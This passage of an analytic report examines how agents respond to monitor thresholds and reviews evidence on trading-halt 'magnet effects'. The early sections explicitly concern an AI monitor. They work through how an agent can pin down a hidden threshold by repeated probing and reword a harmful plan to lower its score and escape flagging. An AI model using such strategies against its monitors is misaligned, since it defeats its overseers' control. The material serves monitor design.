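As the monitor gets noisier, the agent keeps a wider margin from the threshold, but only up to a point. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, even a cautious agent would trigger the intervention about a fifth of the time, so a wide margin adds too little safety to be worth keeping, and the monitor no longer restrains the agent.

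A larger penalty also widens the margin slightly. If *L* doubles to 1.4 while the standard deviation stays at 0.05, the margin grows from 0.09 to 0.11. Risk aversion now matters too, because no choice just below the threshold is completely safe. Calfee and Craswell show that risk-averse defendants have more reason to take extra care when they would have to pay for all the harm they caused.

Noise makes it harder to tell from the scores whether an agent is responding to a threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the scores of an agent that responds perfectly will scatter around 0.51, with no sharp bunching at 0.59. An operator who looks only at the last few hundredths before the threshold could conclude that the agent is ignoring it.

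### How a hidden threshold becomes known

If a hidden threshold stays fixed, an agent can learn something about it from every outcome. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the agent initially knows only that it is between 0 and 1. The agent tries 0.5, and nothing happens, so the threshold must be at least 0.5. It then tries 0.75 and triggers the intervention. It keeps testing the middle of the remaining range, trying 0.625 (intervention), 0.5625 (none) and 0.59375 (none). After five attempts it knows that the threshold is between about 0.594 and 0.625, and after ten it would know it to within 0.001.

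With a penalty of 0.7, the agent earns 1.63 in total over the five attempts while it is learning, slightly more than the 1.5 it would have earned by going to 1.0 each time. After that, it can earn 0.59 per attempt without triggering an intervention.

A costlier intervention protects the secret better. Suppose the agent has found a safe value and knows that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width *w* just above it. It has *N* choices left to make. If it goes up by a small step *h* and nothing happens, it gains *h* on this choice and on every later one. The chance of crossing the threshold is *h*/*w*, and crossing costs *L*. The step is therefore worth taking only if

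*N* × *w* > *L*.

With 100 choices left and a penalty of 0.7 for crossing, the agent has reason to keep testing until the range is 0.007 wide. If the penalty were 70, it would stop while the range was still 0.7 wide and would never learn much. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study the same kind of problem for a manager who does not know at what level pollution starts to cause damage. They examine how the value of experimenting depends on the cost of repairing the damage, what the manager already knows and how much weight the manager gives the future.

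Withholding feedback also slows learning. If an agent finds out whether reviewers flagged an action only after it has taken 50 more, it has to choose those 50 without knowing. If it never finds out, it learns nothing. But trading halts, fines and shutdowns are hard to hide from those they affect. Noise in the score also slows learning somewhat, because an intervention at 0.62 might then be due to an unlucky error, so the agent can no longer rule out half the range with each attempt.

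People can also pool what they learn, so that each person learns from thousands of outcomes while facing the consequences of only one. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in Germany that collected credit records from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. It also quotes a warning by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his coauthors that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem".

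If the operator draws a new threshold for every case, the agent can learn the range the thresholds come from, but past outcomes don't help it predict where in that range the next one will fall. Knowing the range only puts it in the same position as the agent in the worked example. A slowly drifting threshold is between a fixed one and one redrawn for every case. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021) analyzes a seller who has to discover how much a buyer will pay while that amount keeps changing. What the seller learns soon goes out of date, so the seller has to keep experimenting. An agent tracking a drifting threshold would likewise have to keep risking interventions.

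Until the agent has learned the range, it does not know the probabilities, a situation economists call ambiguity. Snow and Warren's *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* shows that uncertainty about the chance of an audit makes taxpayers who dislike ambiguity more honest and those who like it less honest. Because people's attitudes to ambiguity differ widely, Snow and Warren doubt that tax offices gain much by encouraging such uncertainty.

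In the worked example, dislike of ambiguity can even make the agent bolder. Suppose the agent does not know whether the threshold's range is 0.4 to 0.8 or 0.2 to 1.0. Choosing 0.4 gives an expected payoff of 0.4 under the narrow range and 0.225 under the wide one. If the agent considers the two ranges equally likely, it expects about 0.31 and stays at 0.4, because *x* = 1 guarantees only 0.3. But an agent that judges each choice by its worst case prefers the guaranteed 0.3 to 0.225, so it deliberately crosses the threshold.

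### Hiding what counts

An operator who measures several things can also hide how much each one matters. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued as early as 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not predict what the examiners would ask.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes an employer who wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks. Only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If the employer announces how much each task pays, some workers will put all their effort into the easier one. Offering a choice of contracts does not solve this, because workers pick the contract that pays best for the task they find easier. If the employer instead announces that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which task pays more, a worker who dislikes risk will do some of both as insurance.

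A larger difference in pay between the tasks strengthens the insurance motive, but it also exposes the worker to more risk, and the employer must pay him more to accept that risk. Ederer and colleagues found that this extra pay outweighs the benefit if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he is not risk-averse enough or if the employer has little need for balance. Opacity works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the employer loses a lot if either task is neglected.

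The result also depends on limiting the employer to simple pay formulas that give a fixed amount for each unit of measured performance. A sufficiently complicated published contract could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, although he might not understand it. The published threshold of 0.4 is also a known rule that could work but has drawbacks.

Risk aversion matters much more here than in the worked example, where even a risk-neutral agent retreats from the narrow range. A monitor that weighs several kinds of behavior in a way the agent cannot predict would therefore produce balanced caution only if the agent acts as though it is risk-averse.

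### Real restraint and disguise

The agent in the worked example lowers *x* by actually doing less, whereas people in strategic classification usually change only how they appear to the classifier. The standard example is a bank that decides on loans using features such as the number of credit cards an applicant holds. Applicants can change these features, with some effort or expense, without becoming more likely to repay.

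Banks that anticipate this set a higher threshold. In one experiment by Ghalme and colleagues, applicants' values are normally distributed around 0, and those above 0 deserve a loan. Raising the value costs an applicant 1 per unit, and applicants will spend up to 2 to be approved. The bank therefore sets its threshold at about 2, so that all applicants who start above 0, and only they, can reach it.

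This works well if applicants know the threshold. If they have to infer it from other people's results, a slight underestimate excludes far more deserving applicants than a slight overestimate. If the threshold is 2 and they conclude that it is 1.95, everyone who starts between 0 and 1.95 moves only to 1.95, and those who start between 1.95 and 2 stay where they are. All of them are turned down, although they deserved a loan, and they make up about 48% of all applicants. If applicants conclude that the threshold is 2.05, the only ones who lose out are the roughly 2% who start between 0 and 0.05 and think it is out of reach.

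Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the "price of opacity". It was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results and still about 30 after they had seen a hundred, even though their estimates of the threshold were nearly exact by then. In data on about 20,000 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 points to 4 as applicants saw more results.

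These results do not show that a monitor should publish its threshold. The bank relies on deserving applicants to adjust their features, so it makes errors when they misjudge the threshold. With an AI monitor, the agents most eager to adjust may be those with something to hide, and the monitor will catch one that slightly overestimates the threshold. Secrecy does the most harm where honest people have to aim for the threshold. That harm would be smaller if they aimed a little past it, as a careful agent does when its score is noisy.

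Randomizing can remove the reason for disguise. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, while the unqualified half have a 1. An applicant loses 0.5 in utility by changing a 1 into a 2, and gains 1 by being accepted. If the decision-maker accepts only the 2s, all the unqualified applicants change their 1s into 2s, and half the decisions are wrong. No other fixed rule does better. But if the decision-maker accepts all the 2s and a random half of the 1s, changing the feature raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, so the expected gain is no more than the loss. The unqualified applicants then keep their 1s, and 75% of decisions are right.

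Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the most efficient rule can always take this form, with the probability of acceptance rising too slowly for anyone to gain by changing. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on looking qualified. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, find that the best randomized rule is sometimes more accurate than the best fixed one and never less, since a fixed rule is a randomized one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A badly chosen randomized rule can still be less accurate than a fixed one.

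The wide range from 0.2 to 1.0 is the best of the three against disguise, even though it completely failed to restrain the agent. Suppose an agent has a harmful plan that scores 0.85. It cannot make the plan milder, but it can reword the plan to lower the score, and each 0.01 of reduction takes 0.01 of effort. The penalty is again 0.7.

| Threshold | Score after any rewording | Cost of rewording | Chance that the monitor flags the plan |
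|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Random, 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Random, 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.85 | 0 | 81% |

With the wide range, lowering the score by 0.05 reduces the expected penalty by only 0.044, so the agent leaves the plan unchanged and the monitor usually flags it. An operator who wants agents to respond to the threshold by choosing milder actions needs a narrow range or a heavy penalty, while one who mainly fears that agents will disguise their actions wants them not to respond. The studies of legal standards and of strategic classification seem to disagree about randomizing the threshold largely because they assume agents respond in different ways.

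Even a well-chosen randomized rule may be hard to keep to. Once the applicants in Braverman and Garg's example have stopped changing their features, the decision-maker could get every decision right by accepting the 2s and rejecting all the 1s. But applicants who expected this would start changing their features again. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, every randomized rule that beats the best fixed one tempts the decision-maker to abandon it in this way. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently. The employer studied by Ederer and colleagues has less need to make a binding promise, since opacity works in much the same way if the employer decides at the end which task to reward more.

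Braverman and Garg suggest, as an alternative, adding noise to the information itself. If unqualified applicants look like 2s half the time, a decision-maker who accepts every 2 is again right 75% of the time, and nobody gains by trying to look better. They argue that institutions will find it easier to do without information than to hold it and promise not to use it.

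## What price data show near published trading-halt thresholds

Prices are nearly always moving fast before they reach a trading-halt threshold. The minutes before a halt will therefore show heavy trading and large price changes, whether or not traders were thinking about the halt. To find a magnet effect, a researcher has to compare the approach to a threshold with a similar rise or fall that could not have led to a halt.

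### Why prices seem to speed up before any line

Even a price that moves purely at random seems to speed up toward a threshold when a researcher looks back from the moment it arrives. Such a price is always as likely to rise as to fall, but the researcher has selected the moment when it first reached the threshold. Its last moves must therefore have carried it there, while earlier moves could have gone either way.

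The size of this illusion is easy to calculate. Divide the time before the first touch into equal intervals, and measure distances in standard deviations of the price change over one interval. If the price started far enough away, then *k* intervals before the touch its average distance from the line is about

1.6 × √*k*.

The distance to the line is 5.0 with ten intervals to go, 2.3 with two to go and 1.6 with one to go. The price moves 0.26 closer in the first of the ten intervals and 1.6 closer in the last, about six times as much, even though the line does not attract it.

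One way around the problem is to check whether prices speed up more before a real threshold than before an imaginary one. Another is to use a logit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that the next price change will be toward the threshold, given the current distance. This estimate does not work backward from the moment of arrival, so a random price would show no effect of distance. A price with momentum might still show one, because a price near its lower threshold has usually been falling and may be more likely to fall again.

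Researchers can also use difference-in-differences. They measure how much trading changes before a halt, then subtract the change around similar price moves from when the rule did not exist. The remainder is an effect of the rule only if the two sets of price moves were otherwise alike.

### Daily price limits in Taiwan and Korea

Much of the data comes from Asian stock exchanges, because many of them limit how far each stock can move in a day, and stocks reach these limits often. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated toward the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower one. The effect remained after they allowed for momentum and appeared again in data from a different period. They also simulated trading strategies to show that the effect was large enough to matter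 economically.

A later paper with the same main title, *The magnet effect of price limits* (Hsieh, Kim and Yang, 2009), applied a logit model to individual transactions on the same exchange. The next price change was significantly more likely to be a rise near the upper threshold, and more likely to be a fall near the lower one.

*An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect* (Du, Liu and Rhee, 2005) examined 385 stocks on the Korea Stock Exchange from September 1998 to March 1999. No stock could trade more than 12% above or below its previous close until December 7, 1998, when the exchange widened this range to 15%. The stocks reached a threshold 3,460 times, counting only the first time each day.

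For each occasion, Du and colleagues divided the preceding half hour into three-minute intervals. They compared the price change in each interval with the same stock's usual changes on days when it did not reach a threshold. They fitted a curve with a squared term to the results and called the coefficient of that term the acceleration rate. They took a rate significantly above zero as support for the magnet effect.

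The next table compares their results for rising stocks with the random price from the calculation above. All rows except the last are in standard deviations.

| Time before reaching the threshold | Random price | Korean stocks, 12% threshold | Korean stocks, 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 27 minutes | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 15 to 12 minutes | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 9 to 6 minutes | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
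| 6 to 3 minutes | 0.66 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| Last 3 minutes | 1.60 | 3.20 | 2.51 |
| Acceleration rate | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.038 |

The random price also has a positive acceleration rate, so zero is the wrong benchmark. Early in the half hour, Korean stocks moved toward the threshold about as fast as a random price would. Toward the end they moved roughly twice as fast, and a magnet effect would have to explain this excess.

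The most informative of several checks by Du and colleagues uses an imaginary threshold of 12%. In the months when the real threshold was 15%, they looked at 257 rises and 114 falls that passed 12% on the way to 15%. Rising stocks approached the 12% line with an acceleration rate of 0.021, compared with 0.038 for the real threshold. Trading volume also accelerated about half as fast as it did near the real threshold. The rate of 0.021 is close to that of a random price, which suggests that traders paid little attention to the 12% line once it had no consequences.

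However, prices always reached the imaginary threshold before the real one, so more people had noticed the move by the time prices neared the real threshold. Prices might therefore speed up more between 12% and 15% in any market. To test this, Du and colleagues looked at 587 stocks on Nasdaq, an American exchange that had no price limits in 1998. Prices there accelerated toward imaginary thresholds at 12% and 15%, but no faster toward one than the other. That weakens the objection, although Nasdaq may differ from the Korean market in other ways.

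Two further comparisons are less informative. Du and colleagues found that prices did not accelerate at the same time of day on ordinary days, but they had not selected those periods for ending at a threshold, so even a randomly moving price would not accelerate in them. They also found that prices accelerated faster toward the 12% threshold than toward the later 15% one. But the Korean market rose 66% in the 12% period and 20% in the 15% period, and the exchange changed its trading hours on the day it widened the price limit.

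The orders fit the idea that people were afraid of being unable to trade. Over roughly the last 20 minutes, buyers in a rising stock and sellers in a falling one placed more and more orders. They used more market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, and fewer limit orders, which trade only at a price the trader has named or better. Some also changed existing orders to offer a better price.

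### Rising prices and traders who want to reach the threshold

The strong results for rising prices fit poorly with some of the theory. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a threshold below the price attracts it and one above repels it, but in Taiwan the evidence of attraction was stronger for the upper threshold. The Korean results are more mixed. Prices accelerated more toward the lower threshold, but trading was heavier as they approached the upper one.

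Part of the explanation may be that traders expect a price limit to delay a rise rather than end it. About two thirds of the Korean stocks that reached their upper threshold also closed there. Of those, 78% opened higher on the next day they did not reach a threshold. Someone who bought before the stock got stuck at the threshold therefore had a good chance of a profit. *Heating and Cooling-off Effects of Price Limits* lists this wish not to miss a trend separately from the fear of holding a stock that nobody can sell. Du and colleagues add that short selling, a way to bet on a fall, was difficult in Korea at the time, which would have kept trading lighter when prices fell.

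Some traders may deliberately push a price to its threshold. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, used records of individual accounts on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most stocks could rise by at most 10% a day. Large investors tended to buy on the day a stock reached the upper threshold and sell the next day. The more they had bought, the more strongly the price later reversed. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, a summary of this research, describes a popular strategy in which speculators drive a stock up to the threshold to sell it a day later, and reports that this strategy has appeared in cases brought by market authorities.

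This would also make prices speed up near a threshold, but for a different reason. Investors in Subrahmanyam's model hurry because a halt would hurt them, whereas the speculators profit from the other buyers whom the threshold attracts. Shortening the halt would therefore reassure people who are afraid of being stuck, but it would do little to discourage someone who wants the price to reach the threshold.

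Evidence from falling prices in China is contradictory. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* reports that stocks in Shanghai moved faster as they approached their thresholds, which supports the magnet effect. Near the lower threshold, though, trading volume was below normal and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. If sellers were rushing to sell and buyers were willing to take their shares, volume should have been high. Low volume and a wide gap suggest more of a shortage of buyers, who may have preferred to wait.

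Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) analyzed detailed trading data for ordinary mainland shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 in *Statistical Properties and Pre-Hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets*. They came to the opposite conclusion about the same kind of rule, that price limits had a cooling-off effect. Since researchers disagree about the direction of the effect on the same exchange, their choice of period and benchmark probably matters a great deal. For example, a price can approach its limit faster than it would move on an ordinary day but more slowly than it would have moved without the limit.

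### Five-minute pauses on Nasdaq

After the Flash Crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in single stocks for five minutes after sudden price moves, which let researchers compare trading before and after the change. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) collected all 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014. They could use only 195, because they needed steady trading before and after each pause and no other pause within two hours.

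The difference-in-differences comparison uses 1,755 price moves from January 2009 to May 2010, before the rule existed. Each move exceeded 5% within five minutes, occurred in one of the same stocks, and was in the same direction as its matched pause.

Volatility was significantly higher than in the comparison moves in the half hour before a pause, and twice as high for about half an hour afterward. The gap between buying and selling prices was about 10% wider from about 45 minutes before the pause, and trading volume began to rise about 20 minutes before it. These patterns are consistent with a magnet effect.

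But the number of shares that traders offered to buy or sell near the current price also rose before the pause, by about 25%. Hautsch and Horvath argue that the prospect of a pause limits how much people who trade against the trend can lose to better-informed traders in a rout, so more of them are willing to keep their offers open. This is close to the reasoning behind the cooling-off effect. However, orders went against the trend most clearly after the pause, so there is less evidence that these traders slowed the price on its way to the threshold. Hautsch and Horvath also point out that the wider price gap may itself have concentrated offers near the best prices.

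The comparison could exaggerate the rise in volatility. Until April 2013, a pause required a move of 10% within five minutes, but the comparison moves only had to exceed 5%. Bigger moves usually come with more volatility, so the periods around pauses would probably have been more volatile than the comparison periods even if the rule had changed nobody's behavior.

The timing is also hard to explain as a response to an approaching threshold. Under both versions of the rule, the threshold depended on prices during the previous five minutes, so half an hour before a pause, nobody could know what price would trigger it. Traders might have sensed that the stock was unstable enough to be paused at some point, but that expectation is vaguer than the one in the models, where everyone watches the price approach a fixed value.

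According to Hautsch and Horvath's summary, Brogaard and Roshak (2015) found that the pauses made extreme price moves smaller but also made prices slower to react. The moves might have been smaller because traders held back, or only because a pause cuts off a move that would otherwise have continued.

### When a whole market halts: 1997 and 2016

Halts of entire markets affect far more people, but they are so rare that each one is almost a separate case study. On October 27, 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading in the United States for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06, but within 24 minutes the Dow's loss reached the second threshold of 550 points, and trading ended for the day. According to Du and colleagues, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that sellers on the New York Stock Exchange had switched from limit orders to market orders in the nine minutes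 before a halt. Sellers worried about an approaching halt would do this, but they might have done it on such a day even if no halt had been possible.

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It halted the market for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% from the previous close, and closed the market for the day when the fall reached 7%. Chen and colleagues report that the index reached both thresholds on January 4, 2016, the first day of the rule, hitting the second just seven minutes after the halt ended. On January 7 it reached both again, and the market closed for the day half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

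The design made a rush to sell unusually likely. The first two thresholds were two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, and reaching the second closed the market until the next day. Traders also had the 15-minute halt to think about this before trading resumed. The seven minutes on January 4 are therefore among the best illustrations of the magnet effect in any market.

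The price data still do not prove that the threshold changed behavior. Chinese shares had been volatile since the crash of 2015, the currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on January 8. The market also remained turbulent after the circuit breaker was removed. On January 26, for example, Chinese shares fell by about 6%.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these few days. Bongaerts and colleagues see the episode as consistent with their model of market runs. Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in the prices of Chinese index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. According to Kim's *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers* (2026), they found no significant change in volatility or in the chance of a fall near the threshold, but significantly more sudden jumps in price. Whether that counts as a magnet effect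 depends on the measure chosen beforehand. The data also cover only two days on which the market reached a threshold, however many price changes a researcher records.

### March 2020 and ten years of Korean index futures

The four US halts of March 2020 are not a much better test, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, as prices adjusted to overnight news and before most people could react to the threshold. In the fourth, on March 18, the S&P 500 reached the threshold nearly three and a half hours after the opening.

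Korea halted trading on its two main stock markets, the KOSPI for large companies and the Kosdaq for smaller, more speculative ones, on March 13 and again on March 19, 2020. Trading stops for 20 minutes once an index has been down at least 8% for a full minute, and there are further thresholds at 15% and 20%.

Kim, in a master's thesis at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, studied how trading in index futures changes as prices near these thresholds. The futures have price limits at the same percentages. The data cover about 757,000 minutes of trading in KOSPI 200 futures and 724,000 in Kosdaq 150 futures, from August 2016 to May 2025. Kim's first test follows the method that Chen and colleagues applied to US index futures in the 2024 version of their paper. Kim reports that Chen and colleagues found the changes in trading that their model predicts.

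The Korean results also broadly agree with the model. For each percentage point the price moved closer to the threshold, volatility rose by about 0.09 percentage points in KOSPI futures and 0.15 in Kosdaq futures, compared with average volatility of 0.7 and 1.1. In the last percentage point before the threshold, Kosdaq volatility rose by up to 2.7 points more, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Kosdaq futures trade much more thinly, averaging 11 contracts on offer at the best prices compared with 151 for KOSPI futures, so a rush of sellers would move their price further.

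Kim then used a logit model to estimate the chance that the price would fall in the next minute. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the odds of a fall by 2.2% in KOSPI futures and 2.7% in Kosdaq futures. If the chance of a fall is 50% when the price is eight points from the threshold, it rises to 54% at the threshold in KOSPI futures and 55% in Kosdaq futures. The effect is small, but statistically clear because the sample is large.

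The effect may also have little to do with circuit breakers. The average minute in the sample was 8% away from the threshold, and in KOSPI futures half of all minutes were between 7.5% and 8.5% away, so the model mostly describes ordinary days when nobody had reason to worry about a halt. Kim also estimated the effect separately for each year from 2019 to 2023. In both markets, it was about twice as strong in 2023, which had no halts, as in 2020, which had halts on two days. If fear of being unable to trade caused the effect, one would expect it to be stronger in 2020.

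Kim suggests a different explanation for the year-to-year changes. The effect was weaker in years when well-informed traders made up a larger share of the market, perhaps because such traders hold back to avoid triggering a halt, as Subrahmanyam's 1997 model predicts. But this explanation rests on five years of data. Informed trading was also more common in Kosdaq futures, yet the effect there was slightly stronger on average.

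Other results from the thesis do not support a magnet effect. Sudden downward jumps in KOSPI futures became significantly rarer near the threshold. In both markets, average returns over the next minute rose as prices approached the threshold. Chen and colleagues' model predicts these higher returns, because a depressed price has to offer buyers a higher return, but one would not expect them if the threshold were pulling prices down.

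Kim analyzed every trade in March 2020, about 6 million in KOSPI futures and 1.1 million in Kosdaq futures. Kim found no clear pattern close to the threshold in KOSPI futures. In Kosdaq futures, when the price was within two ticks of the threshold (a tick is the smallest possible price change), moving one tick closer raised the odds of a further fall by about 21%. The increase was 12% within ten ticks and 1.3% within fifty.

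Kim considers this strong evidence of a magnet effect. But the equation has no separate term for being close to the threshold, only one for the distance within the close range. Taken at face value, its coefficients imply that a fall was less likely two ticks from the threshold than much further away. Over the last two ticks, the odds only returned to normal, whereas a magnet effect should raise them above normal.

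The thesis also lacks a comparison group. Korea had a market-wide circuit breaker throughout the period, so Kim could not observe how futures prices behave after a fall of 6% or 7% when no halt is possible. Volatility tends to rise when markets fall, with or without a circuit breaker. Kim tried to account for this by including recent price changes in the model, but prices may not behave the same way on a few days of panic as on the thousands of calm days that dominate the estimates.

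### Korea's record number of pauses in 2026

Korea also has a milder rule, known as a "sidecar", which suspends program trading (large batches of orders that computers place automatically) for five minutes. On the KOSPI, a sidecar starts when KOSPI 200 futures have been up or down at least 5% for a minute. It blocks program orders only in the direction of the move. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, and futures trading continues.

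Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that by July 30, 2026, the exchange had activated sidecars 43 times that year on the KOSPI and 29 times on the Kosdaq. The KOSPI had 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. On July 28 and 29, sidecars failed to stop the fall, and the market reached the threshold for a full halt. Critics told the Korea Times that investors may hurry to place orders before a sidecar stops program trading, which would push prices toward the threshold. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, countered that the fall was a correction after the market had overheated.

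The number of sidecars can't show whether a fixed threshold changes behavior, because prices reach the threshold much more often when markets are volatile. Suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. In a year of 250 trading days, the market will then close at least 5% away from the previous close on about 3 days. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, it will do so on about 24 days. Making the market one and a half times as volatile therefore produces about eight times as many crossings, even if no one responds to the threshold differently.

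Near misses would be more revealing than a count of sidecars, which leaves out every occasion on which the market moved 4.5% and turned back. If the prospect of a sidecar pulls prices toward the 5% threshold, a 4.5% move should grow to 5% more often than in a comparable market without the rule. A researcher could also check whether the day's largest move falls between 4.5% and 5% unusually rarely, much as economists look for bunching in the incomes people report to the tax office.

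A sidecar may also have less of a magnet effect than a full halt, because shareholders can still sell while program trading is suspended and so have less to fear from waiting. The firms whose program orders the rule blocks have the most reason to hurry. Determining whether they sold ahead of the threshold in 2026 would require data on who placed which orders, and when.

### What a count of studies is worth

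Sifat and Mohamad (2020) reviewed this literature in *A Survey on the Magnet Effect of Circuit Breakers in Financial Markets*. According to Kim, they counted 33 empirical studies from 1997 to 2019, of which 21 supported the magnet effect. This proportion doesn't measure the probability that the effect is real or the share of markets in which it occurs.

Such a count gives every study equal weight, regardless of method. A researcher who finds that prices accelerate toward a threshold, but does not compare this with an imaginary threshold, will report a magnet effect even if prices move at random. Several studies also use data from the same few exchanges, so they are not independent. Journals may also be more likely to publish a paper that finds a harmful side effect than one that finds nothing.

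The count also combines studies of different rules, and most of the research concerns price limits on single stocks. Unlike a market-wide halt, a price limit lets trading continue, and a single speculator may be able to push a stock's price to its limit. Even 21 sound studies of single stocks would therefore provide little evidence about the 7% threshold in the S&P 500.

Differences between markets may be more informative than the total. Du and colleagues list four studies of futures, published between 1989 and 2001, none of which found a magnet effect. They covered US Treasury bonds, farm products and other commodities, and the Japanese Nikkei index. One of them, Arak and Cook (1997), examined mornings after large overnight moves in Treasury bond futures. It found that prices tended to reverse after the opening, which Arak and Cook took as a sign of a calming effect.

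Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) offered a reason why a magnet effect might be weak in Nikkei futures. The same contract traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and traders who bought in one place and sold in the other kept the two prices closely linked. Someone who could not sell in Osaka might still be able to sell in Singapore, so they had less reason to hurry. If that is right, a magnet effect depends less on how close the price is to the threshold than on whether people can trade elsewhere once the price reaches it.

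## Exchanges that hide, adjust or randomize their triggers

If traders rush to trade because they know a threshold is near, an exchange might calm them by keeping the threshold secret. A few exchanges have done this, though mainly to stop traders from triggering halts on purpose. Their records are the closest thing to market evidence on whether knowing a threshold changes traders' behavior.

### Why a few exchanges keep thresholds secret

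Few exchanges hide their thresholds. In the 2016 survey by Clapham and colleagues, 38 of the 44 trading venues that answered had circuit breakers, and 92% of these published both their thresholds and how they set them. According to the survey's summary, three exchanges withheld details such as the width of their price ranges. According to the main text, only two of them hid their thresholds, and the third hid only the model behind its published thresholds. The two were apparently Deutsche Börse, which runs the Xetra trading system in Frankfurt, and the Irish Stock Exchange, since the survey lists their thresholds as unpublished.

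All 17 market-wide halts in the survey had published thresholds. The hidden thresholds applied to volatility interruptions, which put a single stock into an auction. In these two cases, the auction lasted about two minutes. The evidence on secrecy therefore comes from short interruptions during which people can still place orders, not from halts that keep investors from exiting their positions.

Hiding the threshold does make it harder to cause an interruption on purpose, as these exchanges intended. Suppose a stock is down 2.9% and the threshold is 3%. A trader who knows the threshold and wants to stop continuous trading only has to push the price down another 0.1 percentage points. If the trader knows only that the threshold is between 2.5% and 4%, they may have to push the price down by more than a full point, which costs more and could fail.

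### Interruptions in Frankfurt and Madrid

Clapham, Gomber and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Excess Volatility*, compared Xetra with the Madrid stock exchange, which published its thresholds. They studied the large companies in each country's main index from January 2011 to September 2015. Their sample contained 3,271 interruptions after they dropped those that overlapped or came too close to a scheduled auction.

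Both exchanges used two thresholds for each stock. The "dynamic" one limited how far the price could move from the last trade, and the wider "static" one limited how far it could move from the last auction price. The changes in the table are from the 15 minutes before an interruption to the 15 minutes after it.

| | Xetra | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds published | No | Yes |
| Static threshold | Mostly about 3% (estimated) | Usually 4% to 10% |
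| Usual length of an interruption | 2 to 2.5 minutes | 5 to 5.5 minutes |
| Interruptions studied | 2,337 | 934 |
| Change in volatility | −23% | −20% |
| Change in the value of orders near the current price | −10% | −19% |
| Auctions that reversed the price's direction | 50% | 41% |

Clapham and colleagues measured volatility as the standard deviation of a stock's trade prices divided by their average. They used a regression to estimate how much of the fall in volatility was due to disclosure, the length of the interruption, the width of the threshold and market conditions. Disclosure had no significant effect on volatility or on the value of orders near the current price.

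This is weak evidence that disclosure makes no difference. Average volatility fell by 0.08 percentage points on Xetra and 0.10 in Madrid. The estimated effect of publishing the thresholds was a further fall of about 0.1 points, as large as the average fall itself. It was not statistically significant because the margin of error was at least that large.

The regression also has a more basic problem. It includes a separate term for each stock to allow for lasting differences between companies. But each stock belongs to only one exchange, so these terms also absorb any lasting difference between Frankfurt and Madrid, including the difference in disclosure. The disclosure estimate then just compares two stocks, one from each exchange, that serve as baselines for the others.

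Even a sound estimate would have measured what happened after an interruption began, but an exchange worried about a magnet effect needs to know what traders did beforehand.

### Did trading slow down or speed up?

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied that question using the same number of interruptions from two major European venues. He tested whether trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders accelerated close to an interruption. All three gradually slowed toward the threshold, and before interruptions caused by falling prices, the price began to reverse. This held for both published and hidden thresholds, and regardless of the share of trading by high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

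These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Clapham and colleagues plotted the number of trades, the volume and the volatility in moving 30-second windows. On both exchanges, all three rose shortly before an interruption, and the number of trades rose especially sharply.

Both descriptions could be accurate. If a stock has 10 trades in one ten-second interval, then 30, 45 and 50 in the next three, trading is much busier than usual, but the increases are getting smaller. The burst may also be a cause of the interruption rather than a response to its approach. A large sell order that matches with twenty buyers counts as twenty trades and could itself push the price to the threshold.

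The spike is also less informative than it looks, because even a randomly moving price seems to speed up before it reaches a threshold. The slowdown is the more surprising finding because it goes against this bias.

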